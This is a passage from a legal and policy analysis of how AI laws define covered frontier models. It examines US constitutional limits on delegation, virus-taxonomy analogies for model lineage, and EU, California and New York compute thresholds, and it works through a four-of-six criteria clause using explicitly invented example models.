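The executive order meets only one of the five standards, by naming the person who decides. It also says that it creates no rights enforceable in court. A developer could still sue over a separate action such as an export control, but the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most export controls from public comment and ordinary judicial review. The developer would probably have to argue that the government had violated the Constitution or acted entirely outside its powers.

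### What American law allows

The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, and under the nondelegation doctrine Congress may not give that power away. The Supreme Court applies this limit loosely. Since 1928 it has required Congress to give an agency only an "intelligible principle" to follow, and it has struck down laws for lacking one only in 1935. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it voted six to three to uphold a law that lets the Federal Communications Commission set the charges that fund a telephone and internet subsidy, with no fixed limit on the amount.

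The AI bills would very likely pass this test. The FRONTIER Act ties its thresholds to a detailed definition of catastrophic risk. The AI Incident Reporting Act uses the looser term "significant risks", but the Court has accepted vaguer phrases. A law that carries criminal penalties can also pass. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Court unanimously upheld a law that let the Attorney General temporarily add drugs to the list of banned substances to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety.

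Copying the ICTV itself would be harder, because it is a private scientific body. The Supreme Court ruled in 1936 that Congress could not give some coal companies the power to set binding rules for others. The *Consumers' Research* decision confirmed that a private group may help an agency as long as the agency stays in charge. An American equivalent of a Study Group could therefore draft criteria for AI models, but a government official would need the power to reject them.

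Another ruling would prevent Congress from copying the European veto, which lets either Parliament or the Council block the Commission's delegated acts. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Court decided that a single house of Congress cannot cancel an executive decision by voting against it, because a measure with legal effect has to pass both houses and go to the president. The approval clause in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act avoids this problem by requiring that full process, but this makes every update as hard to pass as a new law.

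*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) limits what an agency can do with a vague definition. For 40 years, courts had accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous federal law if it was reasonable. Judges must now decide for themselves what the law means. Suppose Congress passed a law covering "highly capable models" and an agency issued guidance defining these as any models with three of five listed abilities. A court could consider the agency's reading and then adopt a different one.

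The result would be different if Congress had told the agency to choose the criteria. The Court said in *Loper Bright* that a law may expressly give an agency the power to define a term. Judges then check that the agency stayed within that power and gave good reasons for its choice. A similar clause in the ICTV's Code gives Study Groups their power over criteria. An American statute that used a general definition would need an equally explicit clause, like the one in the AI Incident Reporting Act.

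An agency can't safely rely on an old law that doesn't mention AI for such power. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance. Just Security similarly argues that courts would quickly block a mandatory permit system based on the June 2026 order, because the order invokes no statute that would allow one.

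Constitutional due process also requires fair notice: people must be able to know what a law requires before the government punishes them for breaking it. Courts tolerate more vagueness when the law regulates businesses and the penalty is a fine. A k-of-n test with measurable properties should give enough notice. A law that covered any model with "many" of a list of properties, and fined developers who guessed wrong, would be at much greater risk of failing this requirement. An agency could reduce that risk by deciding which models were covered and telling their developers before any duty began.

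The executive order avoids the fair notice problem as long as taking part is truly voluntary. If Congress made the framework compulsory and kept the threshold classified, the government would have to tell each developer privately that its model was covered. That could work for the few companies already in regular contact with the White House, but a company training its first large model might not know to ask.

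## Descent in viruses and in AI models

The ICTV requires the members of a virus species to share an ancestor. Many AI models have ancestors too, because developers often build new models from existing ones. A law that covers a model therefore needs a rule for whether it also covers that model's descendants. These are called derivative models, and people make them by fine-tuning, merging, distillation or similar means.

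An official can count a model's parameters by examining that model alone, but must compare it with other models or trust someone's records to find out where it came from. Van Regenmortel, drawing on the philosophers Martin Mahner and Mario Bunge, argued in 2016 that ancestry is only a relation between things, and repeated a suggestion that biologists who reject essences had turned descent into a new essence. A law that covered all the descendants of certain models would also treat descent as an essence. The class would be monothetic, because descent would be the one property necessary and sufficient for membership.

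### How one model comes from another

Fine-tuning and further training by the original developer both start from the parent model's parameters, though further training may last much longer. Some developers leave the parent's parameters unchanged and train only an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that works alongside them. Others quantise a model, storing its parameters less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware.

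A model made in any of these ways usually keeps most of its parent's abilities, and it can keep the parent's weaknesses too. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that prompts attackers design to make a parent model misbehave work better on its fine-tuned descendants than prompts designed against unrelated models do.

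Merging combines the parameters of two or more models, often by taking a weighted average:

θ = w × θ₁ + (1 − w) × θ₂

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the parents' parameters and w is the share from the first parent. If a parameter is 0.8 in one parent and 0.4 in the other, an equal merge gives 0.6. Averaging requires parents with the same architecture, so that their parameters correspond, but takes very little computation.

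Distillation trains a new model on a parent model's outputs without copying its parameters. The new model can therefore have a different architecture, and its developer may have used the parent only through an online service. The new model inherits only the behaviour that appears in the parent's outputs.

A product name is poor evidence of descent, because a company can train a model from scratch and sell it under an old name. The new model may share data and code with the old one, but it has none of the old parameters.

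| How the new model is made | What it inherits | How an outsider might show descent |
|---|---|---|
| Further training or fine-tuning | The parent's parameters, as a starting point | Compare parameters, or test the model on the training examples |
| Adapter or quantisation | Nearly all the parent's parameters | Compare parameters |
| Merging | A mixture of several parents' parameters | Compare parameters with each possible parent |
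| Distillation | Behaviour | Similar outputs are a clue, but proof usually needs training records |
| Retraining under the same name | The name, and perhaps data and code | Training records |

### Family trees on Hugging Face

The largest study of model descent is *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025), which covers 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public library of AI models. People who upload a model there can record which model it came from, and the researchers used these records to draw family trees.

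One tree starts with IBM's Granite 3.1 and contains 147 models in five generations. Eighteen of them were made directly from Granite, five by fine-tuning and the other 13 by quantisation. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, had further models derived from them. Some other families on the site extend nearly 40 generations.

The researchers also measured how much related models resemble each other by comparing the short text stored with each model, which lists details such as its licence, languages and task. Members of the same family were more alike than models picked at random. However, two models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more, on average, than they resembled the parent.

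Random mutation would make a model resemble its parent more than its siblings, because siblings are two steps apart on the tree and a parent and child are only one. Since the observed pattern is the opposite, Laufer and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning tends to push models in the same direction. For example, a base model often supports many languages, while its descendants list only English. Changes of task were even more regular, and the researchers could rank the tasks in an order that matched 95 per cent of the changes from parent to child.

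This evidence concerns descriptions of models, not their parameters or abilities, and some of the resemblance may come from software that fills in the descriptions automatically. Even so, the evidence is a reason not to infer from two models' similarity that one descends from the other, since the two most similar models in a family may be siblings.

The family trees are also incomplete because they include only the links that people recorded. For instance, Alibaba released its Qwen1.5 model in several sizes, but the study treats these as unrelated.

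Conditions attached to a parent model often don't carry over to its descendants. About 15 per cent of the 320,065 parent-child links the researchers checked involved a change of licence, usually to a more permissive one. Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on a modified version to include a copy of the agreement, yet when descendants of Gemma models changed licence, they most often switched to one without that condition. Children also have less documentation, with descriptions about half as long as their parents' on average. A law that relied on each developer to pass safety information to the next would need a way to enforce this.

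### Finding a model's parent

Outsiders can sometimes work out a model's parent without relying on the developer's word. Ogawa and colleagues describe several earlier methods. One compares the models' parameters, which is impossible if they are secret. Another, PhyloLM, compares models' outputs and builds a tree using neighbour joining, a technique from biology. The tree places every model at the tip of a branch, as biologists do with living species whose ancestors have disappeared. But an AI model's parent often still exists, and PhyloLM cannot show which of two related models came first.

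Ogawa and colleagues' own method determines the direction of descent from the probability that a model assigns to a given answer. Fine-tuning raises this probability for its training examples, and any model later made from the fine-tuned one inherits most of the increase.

Suppose someone fine-tunes model R on arithmetic to make X, then fine-tunes X on translation to make Y. Y is better than R at both tasks but better than X only at translation, which suggests that X is Y's parent and R its grandparent. X can't be the child of Y, because X shows no sign of the translation training. The method scores every possible pair this way and picks the tree with the highest total score.

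In tests on 25 small family trees, most with seven models, the method identified the right parent 74 per cent of the time when it used the actual fine-tuning examples. Guessing would have been right 13 to 17 per cent of the time.

Those conditions were favourable because the researchers knew the original base model and every fine-tuning task, and no model was missing from the trees. They also left out merged models, which have more than one parent and so do not fit the trees. A test that is wrong in a quarter of cases could hardly justify fining a company, but a regulator could use it to check whether the company's training records are plausible.

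*Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) tests models from the Llama and Qwen families, including merged models. It uses pairs of siblings in place of grandparents and grandchildren, on the grounds that both pairs are two rounds of fine-tuning apart. This substitution is questionable because Laufer and colleagues found that siblings were more alike than grandparents and grandchildren, at least in their descriptions.

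None of this work solves the problem of distillation. Ogawa and colleagues count only fine-tuning as descent, so a distilled model would have no parent in their trees.

### Viruses with several parents

Viruses can have more than one parent too. Recombination joins pieces of different viruses' genomes into one. It often happens when two viruses infect the same cell and the enzyme copying one genome switches to the other partway through. Reassortment occurs in viruses whose genomes are divided into segments, such as influenza A, which has eight. If two influenza A viruses infect the same cell, their offspring can have any of 2^8 = 256 combinations of segments, 254 of which include segments from both parents.

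After either process, a single family tree cannot represent the whole genome, so the ICTV's requirement that a species be monophyletic is hard to apply. Taxonomists partly avoid the problem by defining broad species, such as the one for influenza A viruses, so that most swapping happens within them.

The begomovirus Study Group assigns a virus that qualifies for two species to the one containing its closest match. This rule would be easy to exploit in AI law. A developer could merge a covered model with a slightly larger share of an uncovered one, and the result would count as a descendant of the uncovered model. A law could prevent this by covering any model with at least one covered parent, but coverage would then spread with every merge. Laufer and colleagues found that merges are much rarer than other kinds of derivation. They think nearly all models on Hugging Face could end up connected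 in one family if merging becomes popular.

A law does not have to make its classes monophyletic, however. It could exempt a model that has lost its parent's dangerous abilities, then cover it again if further training restores them. American regulators treat weakened strains of listed viruses in much the same way.

### Where the comparison with viruses fails

The viruses most like AI models are the ones people make, which the ICTV does not classify. Under Rule 3.5 of its Code, artificially created viruses and laboratory hybrids "will not be given taxonomic consideration" and are left to "acknowledged international specialist groups". The Code gives no reason, but a possible one is that a laboratory could produce new combinations indefinitely, and naming them all would achieve little.

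Regulators can't leave out artificial viruses as easily as Rule 3.5 does, because a laboratory hybrid may be more dangerous than either parent. The American list of dangerous pathogens includes some hybrids. An AI law that followed Rule 3.5 would cover nothing, because every AI model is artificial. The rule does give slight support to delegation, since it leaves artificial viruses to other specialists instead of attempting a general definition.

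The ICTV also has much better evidence of descent than an AI regulator would. Its Code requires a public genome sequence for each new species that includes all the main protein-coding genes, so anyone can check the proposed relationships. Many developers keep their models' parameters secret, and publishing the parameters of a dangerous model would let anyone run it. A regulator would need confidential access to the parameters or to training records, and outsiders would have to trust its findings.

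AI models can also change faster than virus species do. Viruses mutate constantly, but most mutations leave a virus in the same species, so the ICTV can use a slow procedure for recognizing new species. A developer can fine-tune a model within days to change what it does, and might replace the model before a committee could place it in a family.

Distillation has no close counterpart in viruses. Unrelated viruses can evolve similar features, but one virus does not acquire another's features by imitating it. If taxonomists applied their usual methods to a distilled model, they would compare its parameters with the parent's, find nothing in common and conclude the two were unrelated. That conclusion would often be wrong for the purposes of a safety law, because the distilled model may have learned the ability that made the parent dangerous.

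Developers can also choose their methods with the law in mind. If the law imposed duties for fine-tuning a covered model but not for distilling it, some companies would have a good reason to distil.

### When a changed model counts as a new one

Sun and colleagues define a model by its parameters and architecture. Read strictly, this definition means that every round of training produces a new model, which would be impractical for a law that required a report on each one. But the definition does separate changes to a model from changes to the product around it, such as new standing instructions for a chatbot.

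A court in China relied on a similar distinction in a dispute over an application called AlienChat, whose developers had been convicted of producing obscene material. According to Sun and colleagues, the court faulted the developers, not the underlying model, because parts of the application outside the model had elicited the material.

In its guidelines, the European Commission interprets "the same model" broadly. A model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, the main run that builds its general abilities, and includes anything the same provider does to the model afterwards, before or after release. Throughout, the provider must keep the model's documentation up to date and, if the model has systemic risk, keep assessing that risk. A new large pre-training run starts a new model, even if the product name stays the same.

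Under this approach, providers do not have to start again after each update, but they must still consider what the update changed. It is less clear how the approach applies to a small model that a provider distils from its own larger one. The Commission mentions distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins.

A model's descent can affect its compliance deadline. According to the Commission's General FAQ, providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance. A provider that has substantially retrained an older model since then can apparently still use that deadline, as long as it did not do a new pre-training run.

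California requires a transparency report for a new frontier model and for a "substantially modified version" of an existing one (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same requirement. Its amended text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, requires each large frontier developer to describe in its own safety framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report.

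New York has therefore delegated this criterion to the companies that must comply with it. They must publish their frameworks, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for a first failure to follow one, but a company could still choose a lenient test. Smaller frontier developers must also publish reports but do not have to write a framework, so the act gives them no test. The state office that administers the act could set a common standard through its power to adopt regulations.

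### Rules for changing someone else's model

Suppose company A trains a language model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and releases its parameters. Company B, which has never trained a large model, wants to make its own version and offer it in Europe, California and New York.

Under the European guidelines, B becomes the provider of the modified model only if its changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission uses compute as an indicative test. B normally counts as the provider if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, a threshold of about 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP in this case.

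The Commission made the test relative because training on a given amount of data takes more compute for a larger model. A fixed limit would have restricted changes to large models more than the same changes to small ones. But compute is a weak indicator of how much a modification has changed a model. Erben and colleagues give the example of a small model that became much better at school mathematics after a little fine-tuning. The Commission expects few current modifications to exceed the one-third threshold.

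California's definition adds the compute used for later training to the compute for the original run. If B fine-tunes A's model, the result is a frontier model however little compute B uses, because A's run already exceeded 10^26 operations. That does not necessarily give B any duties. According to the text published by the California Department of Technology, a frontier developer is a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold, and B has used only the compute for its own fine-tuning. The state could argue that A's compute also counts towards B's total, but the wording makes that argument difficult.

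New York now uses the same definitions, but its original bill differed. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered models distilled from these if the distilled model's own compute cost exceeded $5 million. The governor signed the bill in December 2025 and an agreed amendment on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment removed both the cost threshold and the rule on distillation, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

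The table shows B's duties if B lightly fine-tunes, heavily fine-tunes or distils A's model. The costs are based on an assumed 10^18 operations per dollar, the ratio between the original bill's two limits.

| What B does | California, and New York as amended | European guidelines | New York's original bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tunes with 2 × 10^24 FLOP ($2 million) | Probably none | None as a model provider | None |
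| Fine-tunes with 8 × 10^25 FLOP ($80 million) | Probably none | Duties for a model with systemic risk | None |
| Distils with 8 × 10^24 FLOP ($8 million) | None | Ordinary duties for a general-purpose model | None, although the bill covers the model |

The rules differ most over heavy fine-tuning. B has used 40 per cent as much compute as A, so the Commission would treat it as the provider of a new model with systemic risk. B would have to notify the Commission and assess the model's risks, but its documentation would only have to cover its own changes. In California, B could spend months further training one of the most capable models in the world and would probably have no duties to the state.

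California's wording leaves an even larger gap when the original model is just below the threshold. If A used 8 × 10^25 FLOP and B added 3 × 10^25, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 would make the result a frontier model. But neither company would have used 10^26 FLOP, so the model would apparently have no frontier developer. The European test would again make B the provider, because B added more than a third of the compute A used.

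Lawmakers have good reason to exempt most people who modify models. Hugging Face has recorded hundreds of thousands of derivatives, many of them made by individuals who could not assess catastrophic risk and whose changes do little to increase it. That reason does not apply to a company that can spend $80 million on fine-tuning.

New York's original rule on distillation would have covered less than it seemed to. The bill put duties only on large developers, those that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models, so B could spend $8 million copying A's abilities and still have no duties. The rule would mainly have affected leading companies that distilled smaller models from their own large ones. It also required the parent model to meet the 10^26 threshold, so a model distilled from a distilled model was outside the definition.

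Merging fits neither of the remaining tests well. It takes so little compute that it could not pass the one-third mark by itself, however much it changed a model. California's definition refers to "a preceding foundation model" in the singular and does not explain how to add up the compute of two parents. Suppose both parents are fine-tuned versions of one base model that took 8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The merged model can stay below the threshold if the developer counts the base model's compute once, but is above it if the developer counts that compute twice.

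Secrecy affects the European test too. If B cannot find out or estimate how much compute A used, the cut-off becomes a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24, which is one-twentieth of what it would be if A had published its total. B could therefore have the full duties for a fairly modest modification because A kept its compute secret.

A chain of companies could also stay below the European cut-off. If B added 6 × 10^25 FLOP to A's model and company C then added the same amount to B's version, neither would pass one-third, although the final model would have been trained with 60 per cent more compute than A's. The Commission could still argue that C's version was significantly different, since the one-third cut-off is only indicative. But it would first have to know about the chain, and records on Hugging Face suggest that developers often do not document where their models came from.

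## The argument for several criteria set by a specialist body, premise by premise

Nobody appears to have published a comparison between virus species and covered models. The argument assembled here combines claims that taxonomists, lawyers and AI researchers have made separately:

1. No single measurable property tracks the models that a law should cover.
2. A cluster of properties tracks them better.
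3. Specialists can set and revise the cluster faster than a legislature can.
4. The result is still clear enough for developers to obey and officials to enforce.

If all four premises are true, a law should use several criteria and let a specialist body set them. Premises 1 and 2 support a polythetic definition, premise 3 supports delegation, and both conclusions depend on premise 4.

### Premise 1: no single property is enough

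Whether this premise is true depends on the law's purpose. If a legislature only wants to cover the most advanced models, a single numerical threshold based on the largest training runs comes close to doing so. The argument assumes that the law has a harder aim, which is to cover the models that could contribute to a catastrophe.

For that purpose, training compute is an indirect measure. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that compute stands in for capability, which stands in for risk, and that definitions with such layers easily drift from their purpose. The usual threshold was also partly a guess. According to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, the Biden administration chose 10^26 in 2023, when no model on the market had reached it.

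A law that measured risk directly, as a single property, would still need several criteria. Finding weaknesses in software and helping to make a pathogen require different tests, and a model may be good at one and useless at the other. The Institute for Law & AI also argues that risk is even harder to measure than capability.

A better objection is that some of compute's failures come from how people count it. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends including the compute used to train "teacher" models. Under that rule, a small model distilled with 8 × 10^24 FLOP from a teacher that took 3 × 10^26 would be above California's threshold. But no accounting rule helps with a protein model that needed little compute, or with reinforcement learning that adds a lot of ability per operation.

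Premise 1 therefore still stands, at least for compute. Other single properties look no better. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, criticise compute thresholds but say that nobody has found a model property that is a better proxy.

### Premise 2: a cluster does better

The statistical case for a cluster is that separate criteria can correct each other's mistakes. Suppose that 70 per cent of dangerous models and 30 per cent of harmless ones meet each of six criteria, and that the criteria err independently. These figures are invented. The share of models that meet at least k criteria is the sum, for every j from k to 6, of

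C(6, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(6 − j)

where p is 0.7 for dangerous models and 0.3 for harmless ones.

| Rule | Dangerous models covered | Harmless models covered |
|---|---|---|
| One criterion alone | 70% | 30% |
| Any one of six | 99.9% | 88% |
| At least three of six | 93% | 26% |
| At least four of six | 74% | 7% |

Requiring four of the six covers slightly more dangerous models than a single criterion does and far fewer harmless ones.

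Most of that gain disappears if the criteria are not independent. If every model met either all six or none, each rule in the table would give 70 and 30 per cent. The criteria for parameters, data and training compute come close to being met or missed together.

Specialised models cause a worse problem. Tests of general knowledge and autonomy would miss a dangerous protein-design model, and so would a count of its users, all because the model does only one thing. Adding more criteria of this kind would only outweigh the one test that does detect it.

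Philosophers of biology have an account in which a cluster of properties is reliable when some causal mechanism makes the properties tend to occur together. They call this a "homeostatic property cluster". Species are the standard example, and the mechanisms include shared ancestry and reproduction. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) applies this account to artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human mental abilities.

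Pre-training has been a mechanism of this kind for language models, since it improves many abilities at once. Reinforcement learning on chosen tasks or training on biological data can raise one ability much more than the rest. As developers rely more on such methods, a count of a model's properties will probably become a weaker indicator of any particular danger.

There is no direct evidence for premise 2. Bommasani and colleagues recommend combining measures but report no test of whether a combination picks out dangerous models better than compute does. The Institute for Law & AI claims only that partly redundant backup measures can be useful. Researchers could test the premise by asking experts to judge which models in a sample are dangerous, without showing them the criteria, and then counting how often each rule's results differ from their judgments. For now, premise 2 is plausible for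 general models but doubtful for specialised ones.

### Premise 3: specialists are faster

An agency can usually amend a regulation more easily than a legislature can amend a statute, but the process may still be slow. The Institute for Law & AI reports that a US agency needs several months to several years to consult the public and issue a final rule. White House review typically adds several months for important rules.

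An agency can move faster by skipping some steps for good cause, as the Commerce Department did in October 2023 when it waived the usual 30-day wait for a rule on exporting AI chips to China. Congress can also shorten the consultation or set a deadline. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reported that the White House had finished its framework about two months after the president ordered it. That framework is voluntary and secret, so it is weak evidence of how fast a specialist body could set binding criteria in public.

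A body may also leave its power unused. The European Commission apparently has not updated the AI Act's threshold, although Bertuzzi reports that both experts and governments had urged it to. Legislatures sometimes act quickly. New York replaced the definitions in its RAISE Act about three months after the governor signed it.

American export controls on supercomputers show that a specialist body needs the power to replace the measure a law uses, as well as the power to change the threshold. In the 1990s the government defined a supercomputer by the number of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary computers soon reached the threshold, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and the Institute for Law & AI describes the controls as "ineffective at best" for several years afterwards.

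The final version of California's SB 1047 had this weakness. The agency could have changed the compute figures, but it could not have changed the $100 million minimum cost or switched to another measure.

Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time* (2026) makes the more basic objection that after *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court's 2024 decision on agencies' readings of the law, legislators can no longer leave definitions to agencies and must get them right in the statute. An example from the Institute for Law & AI helps show that this goes too far. In 2010 the Department of Energy defined a "small electric motor" as one of 0.25 to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower were not small, and a court deferred to the department. A court today would probably decide for itself which reading was better, because Congress never expressly told the department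 to define the term. Congress can still avoid that result for AI models by expressly giving an agency the power to define which ones a law covers.

Premise 3 therefore holds only if the statute lets the body replace the criteria as well as the numbers. The statute should also set a deadline for each review.

### Premise 4: the result is clear enough

*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019) points out that courts ultimately have to make yes-or-no decisions. A rule that requires k of n measured properties can produce one. *The Switch, the Ladder, and the Matrix* (2024) argues that a good classification for governing AI is fit for its purpose, simple and clear, and stable over time. But a cluster that specialists revise every year gives up some simplicity and stability in the hope of fitting its purpose better.

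Developers would struggle to apply such a rule to themselves, and some would have a reason to misapply it. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI rule in New York that let companies decide whether it covered them. This led to widespread "null compliance", meaning that few companies did anything the rule required.

The best reply is that an agency could apply the criteria and tell each developer the result, as European officials do when they designate a model. But the agency would then have to find the models, get access to them and pay people to test them. Premise 4 is reasonable if an agency does this work, and probably false if developers classify their own models.

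### A model clause and five invented models

A clause that follows the argument could read:

> (1) A covered model is an AI model that the Agency has designated under this section.
>
> (2) The Agency must designate any model that meets at least four of these criteria:
>
> (a) its training took more than 10^26 operations;
>
> (b) it does at least as well on general tests as the best model of a year earlier;
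>
> (c) it can complete, unaided, software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours;
>
> (d) it can carry out a serious cyberattack with little human help;
>
> (e) it can give substantial help in making a biological weapon;
>
> (f) more than ten million people use it each month.
>
> (3) After advice from a panel of specialists, the Agency must publish a description of the test and the cut-off for each criterion. It must review them every year and may replace any criterion.
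>
> (4) A developer's duties begin 30 days after the Agency notifies it of a designation.

The clause applies to any AI model, so a biological model doesn't have to count as general-purpose first, as it would under Annex XIII of the European act. Paragraph 3 expressly lets the agency define the criteria.

The five models in the next table are also invented. The large general model is a leading company's newest product. The distilled model was trained on its outputs and is popular because it is cheap. The biological model only designs proteins. The fourth model owes most of its ability to reinforcement learning, and its developer sells it to a few thousand businesses. The old model dates from early 2025 and still has many users. The compute figures exclude the compute used to train parent models.

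| Invented model | Training compute (FLOP) | Criteria met | At least four of six | 10^26 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large general | 3 × 10^26 | a, b, c, d, e, f | Covered | Covered |
| Small distilled | 8 × 10^24 | b, c, d, f | Covered | Not covered |
| Narrow biological | 2 × 10^24 | e | Not covered | Not covered |
| Reinforcement learning | 6 × 10^25 | b, c, d, e | Covered | Not covered |
| Old, high-compute | 1.2 × 10^26 | a, f | Not covered | Covered |

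The two rules disagree about three of the five models, and the four-of-six rule gives the more sensible answer each time. It covers two models that can carry out serious cyberattacks and drops one that can't. The comparison shows which kinds of model a cluster could add or remove, but it doesn't show that the rule would work better in practice, because the results follow from the invented profiles.

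The distilled model is covered only because it is popular. Before release it has no users and meets only three criteria, so the agency can't designate it until ten million people have access to a tool for cyberattacks. A law meant to prevent harm should not make coverage depend on the number of users in this way.

A developer can check only criterion (a) before training, and nobody can check (f) until after release. No model can meet four criteria until someone has trained and tested it, so the clause can't impose duties during training, such as protecting the model from theft, whereas a 10^26 rule can.

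### When one criterion should be enough

The biological model can help someone make a weapon, but it meets only one criterion, so it is not covered. Lowering k, the number of criteria a model must meet, to three or two would not change that. At k = 1 the agency would have to designate the model, but it would also have to designate any harmless chatbot with ten million users.

A separate compute threshold for biological models would work better, and it would need no polythetic definition. The hypothetical model used 20 times the threshold of 10^23 operations that the revoked American executive order set for such models.

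The other solution is to make the most dangerous abilities sufficient on their own. Paragraph 2 could require the agency to designate any model that meets criterion (d) or (e), as well as any model that meets four of the six criteria. The agency would then have to designate every invented model except the old one.

With that change, however, the count has almost no effect. Six yes-or-no criteria allow 64 profiles, and the 48 that include (d) or (e) are already covered. Of the other 16, only the profile that meets all four remaining criteria reaches a total of four, so the count adds just that one.

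That one profile, a large, capable, autonomous and popular model that has shown no dangerous ability in tests, may still be worth including. The Institute for Law & AI notes that one reason to regulate frontier models separately is that their abilities are hard to predict. It compares this with the American law on toxic substances, which treats a chemical as "new" if it is not on the government's list. A legislature might want to cover a model because it is powerful and unfamiliar, but it could write that into the law directly, without counting criteria.

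A criterion that is sufficient on its own also has to be more accurate than one that only counts toward a total. If two such tests each wrongly flagged 30 per cent of harmless models, and their errors were independent, together they would flag 51 per cent. If each wrongly flagged 2 per cent, together they would flag about 4 per cent. The agency would therefore need demanding tests for (d) and (e), and developers would need a way to contest the results.

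### Regulating developers instead of models

Ball, a policy analyst, and Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, would avoid most of these difficulties by regulating companies instead of models. Their sample clause covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The law would then apply to the company's activities as a whole.

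They think frontier AI is closer to banking than to medicine. American law regulates banks largely as institutions, because financial products change quickly and a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. It regulates medicines one by one, because a drug does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

This approach covers risks that no list of model properties can. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. Two models might be dangerous only in combination, such as a skilled autonomous agent and a model with detailed knowledge of pathogens. Dozens of small models working together might be as dangerous as one large one.

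It also removes the need to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. A covered company could report at regular intervals on any major new abilities in its models, and separately before any decision likely to add a substantial risk, whether or not it called the result a new model.

Their strongest point against the model clause is that if discovering a dangerous ability brings new duties, a developer has a reason not to look for one. The public currently relies on developers for much of what it knows about these abilities, so it would be a serious loss if they stopped looking. An agency could reduce the problem by running the tests itself or requiring them, but it would then need another rule to decide who must submit models for testing.

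Companies might try to evade a spending limit by dividing their research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that in banking and labour law, courts and regulators already treat companies under common control as a single company. They add that such evasion would be easy to notice because there are so few frontier developers.

Small developers are a bigger problem for the spending rule. Suppose start-ups made the distilled and biological models on budgets under $100 million, and companies spending billions made the other three. The spending rule would cover the company that made the reinforcement learning model, which the compute rule misses, but it wouldn't cover either start-up. Even if the start-up that made the biological model spent $1 billion, the rule wouldn't cover it, because the sample clause counts only research aimed at a wide range of intellectual tasks.

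Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that spending limits may not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and say they have no "very good answer" for that case.

Bommasani and colleagues consider general limits based on a developer's size undesirable for a similar reason. They cite the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small organisation with an influential model, and warn that such limits could also cover large firms in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. Counting only spending on AI research would mostly avoid covering those large firms, but could still miss small developers like DeepSeek. In April 2025 comments on a draft of their report, the Institute for Law & AI also preferred compute, combined with other measures, to limits based on the developer.

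The two approaches work well together because they suit different duties. Spending is a good basis for duties about security, staff and internal procedures, and it could also determine who must submit models for testing. Rules about releasing a dangerous model have to apply to the model, whoever made it.

### Compute as a marker for capability

A second alternative is to keep the compute threshold but use it only as a diagnostic marker for a class that the law defines by capability. Heim and Koessler recommend this kind of use. Developers would have to notify the regulator of any model above the threshold, and evaluations would then help determine which safeguards the model needs.

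California considered a version in a May 2024 draft of SB 1047. The draft covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and also any model trained with enough compute that it could "reasonably be expected" to perform as well as a model above that figure in 2024. The second test was meant to keep the level of ability fixed as algorithms improved. But no model passed 10^26 until Grok-3 in February 2025, so nobody could have measured the performance the draft used as its standard. The legislature later replaced this test, which had broadened the definition, with the minimum cost, which narrowed it.

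Maldonado proposes that Congress direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing body, to maintain a definition based on capabilities relevant to catastrophic risk. CAISI would consult industry in developing the definition and update it regularly. The proposal delegates the definition to a specialist body but does not make it polythetic.

The marker should be much lower than 10^26 if it only leads to a notification and a test. All five invented models took more than 10^24 FLOP, so with a threshold there, the agency would be notified of all of them. If it then designated every model with a dangerous cyber or biological ability, the law would cover the first four but not the old one. This simpler rule gives the same result as the amended clause.

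The main drawback is the number of models the agency would have to test. Many harmless models are above 10^24 FLOP, so the agency would need a cheap first test and a fuller one for the models that did badly on it. Some dangerous models would still be below the threshold, so the agency would also need the power to designate those.

This approach still needs several criteria, since "capability" covers several abilities and someone must decide which ones count. But instead of counting unlike properties, it uses a short list of dangers, any one of which is enough for the law to cover a model. The agency then uses compute and popularity to help decide which models to examine first, and no longer gives them the same weight as the ability to help make a weapon.

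### Capture of the specialist body

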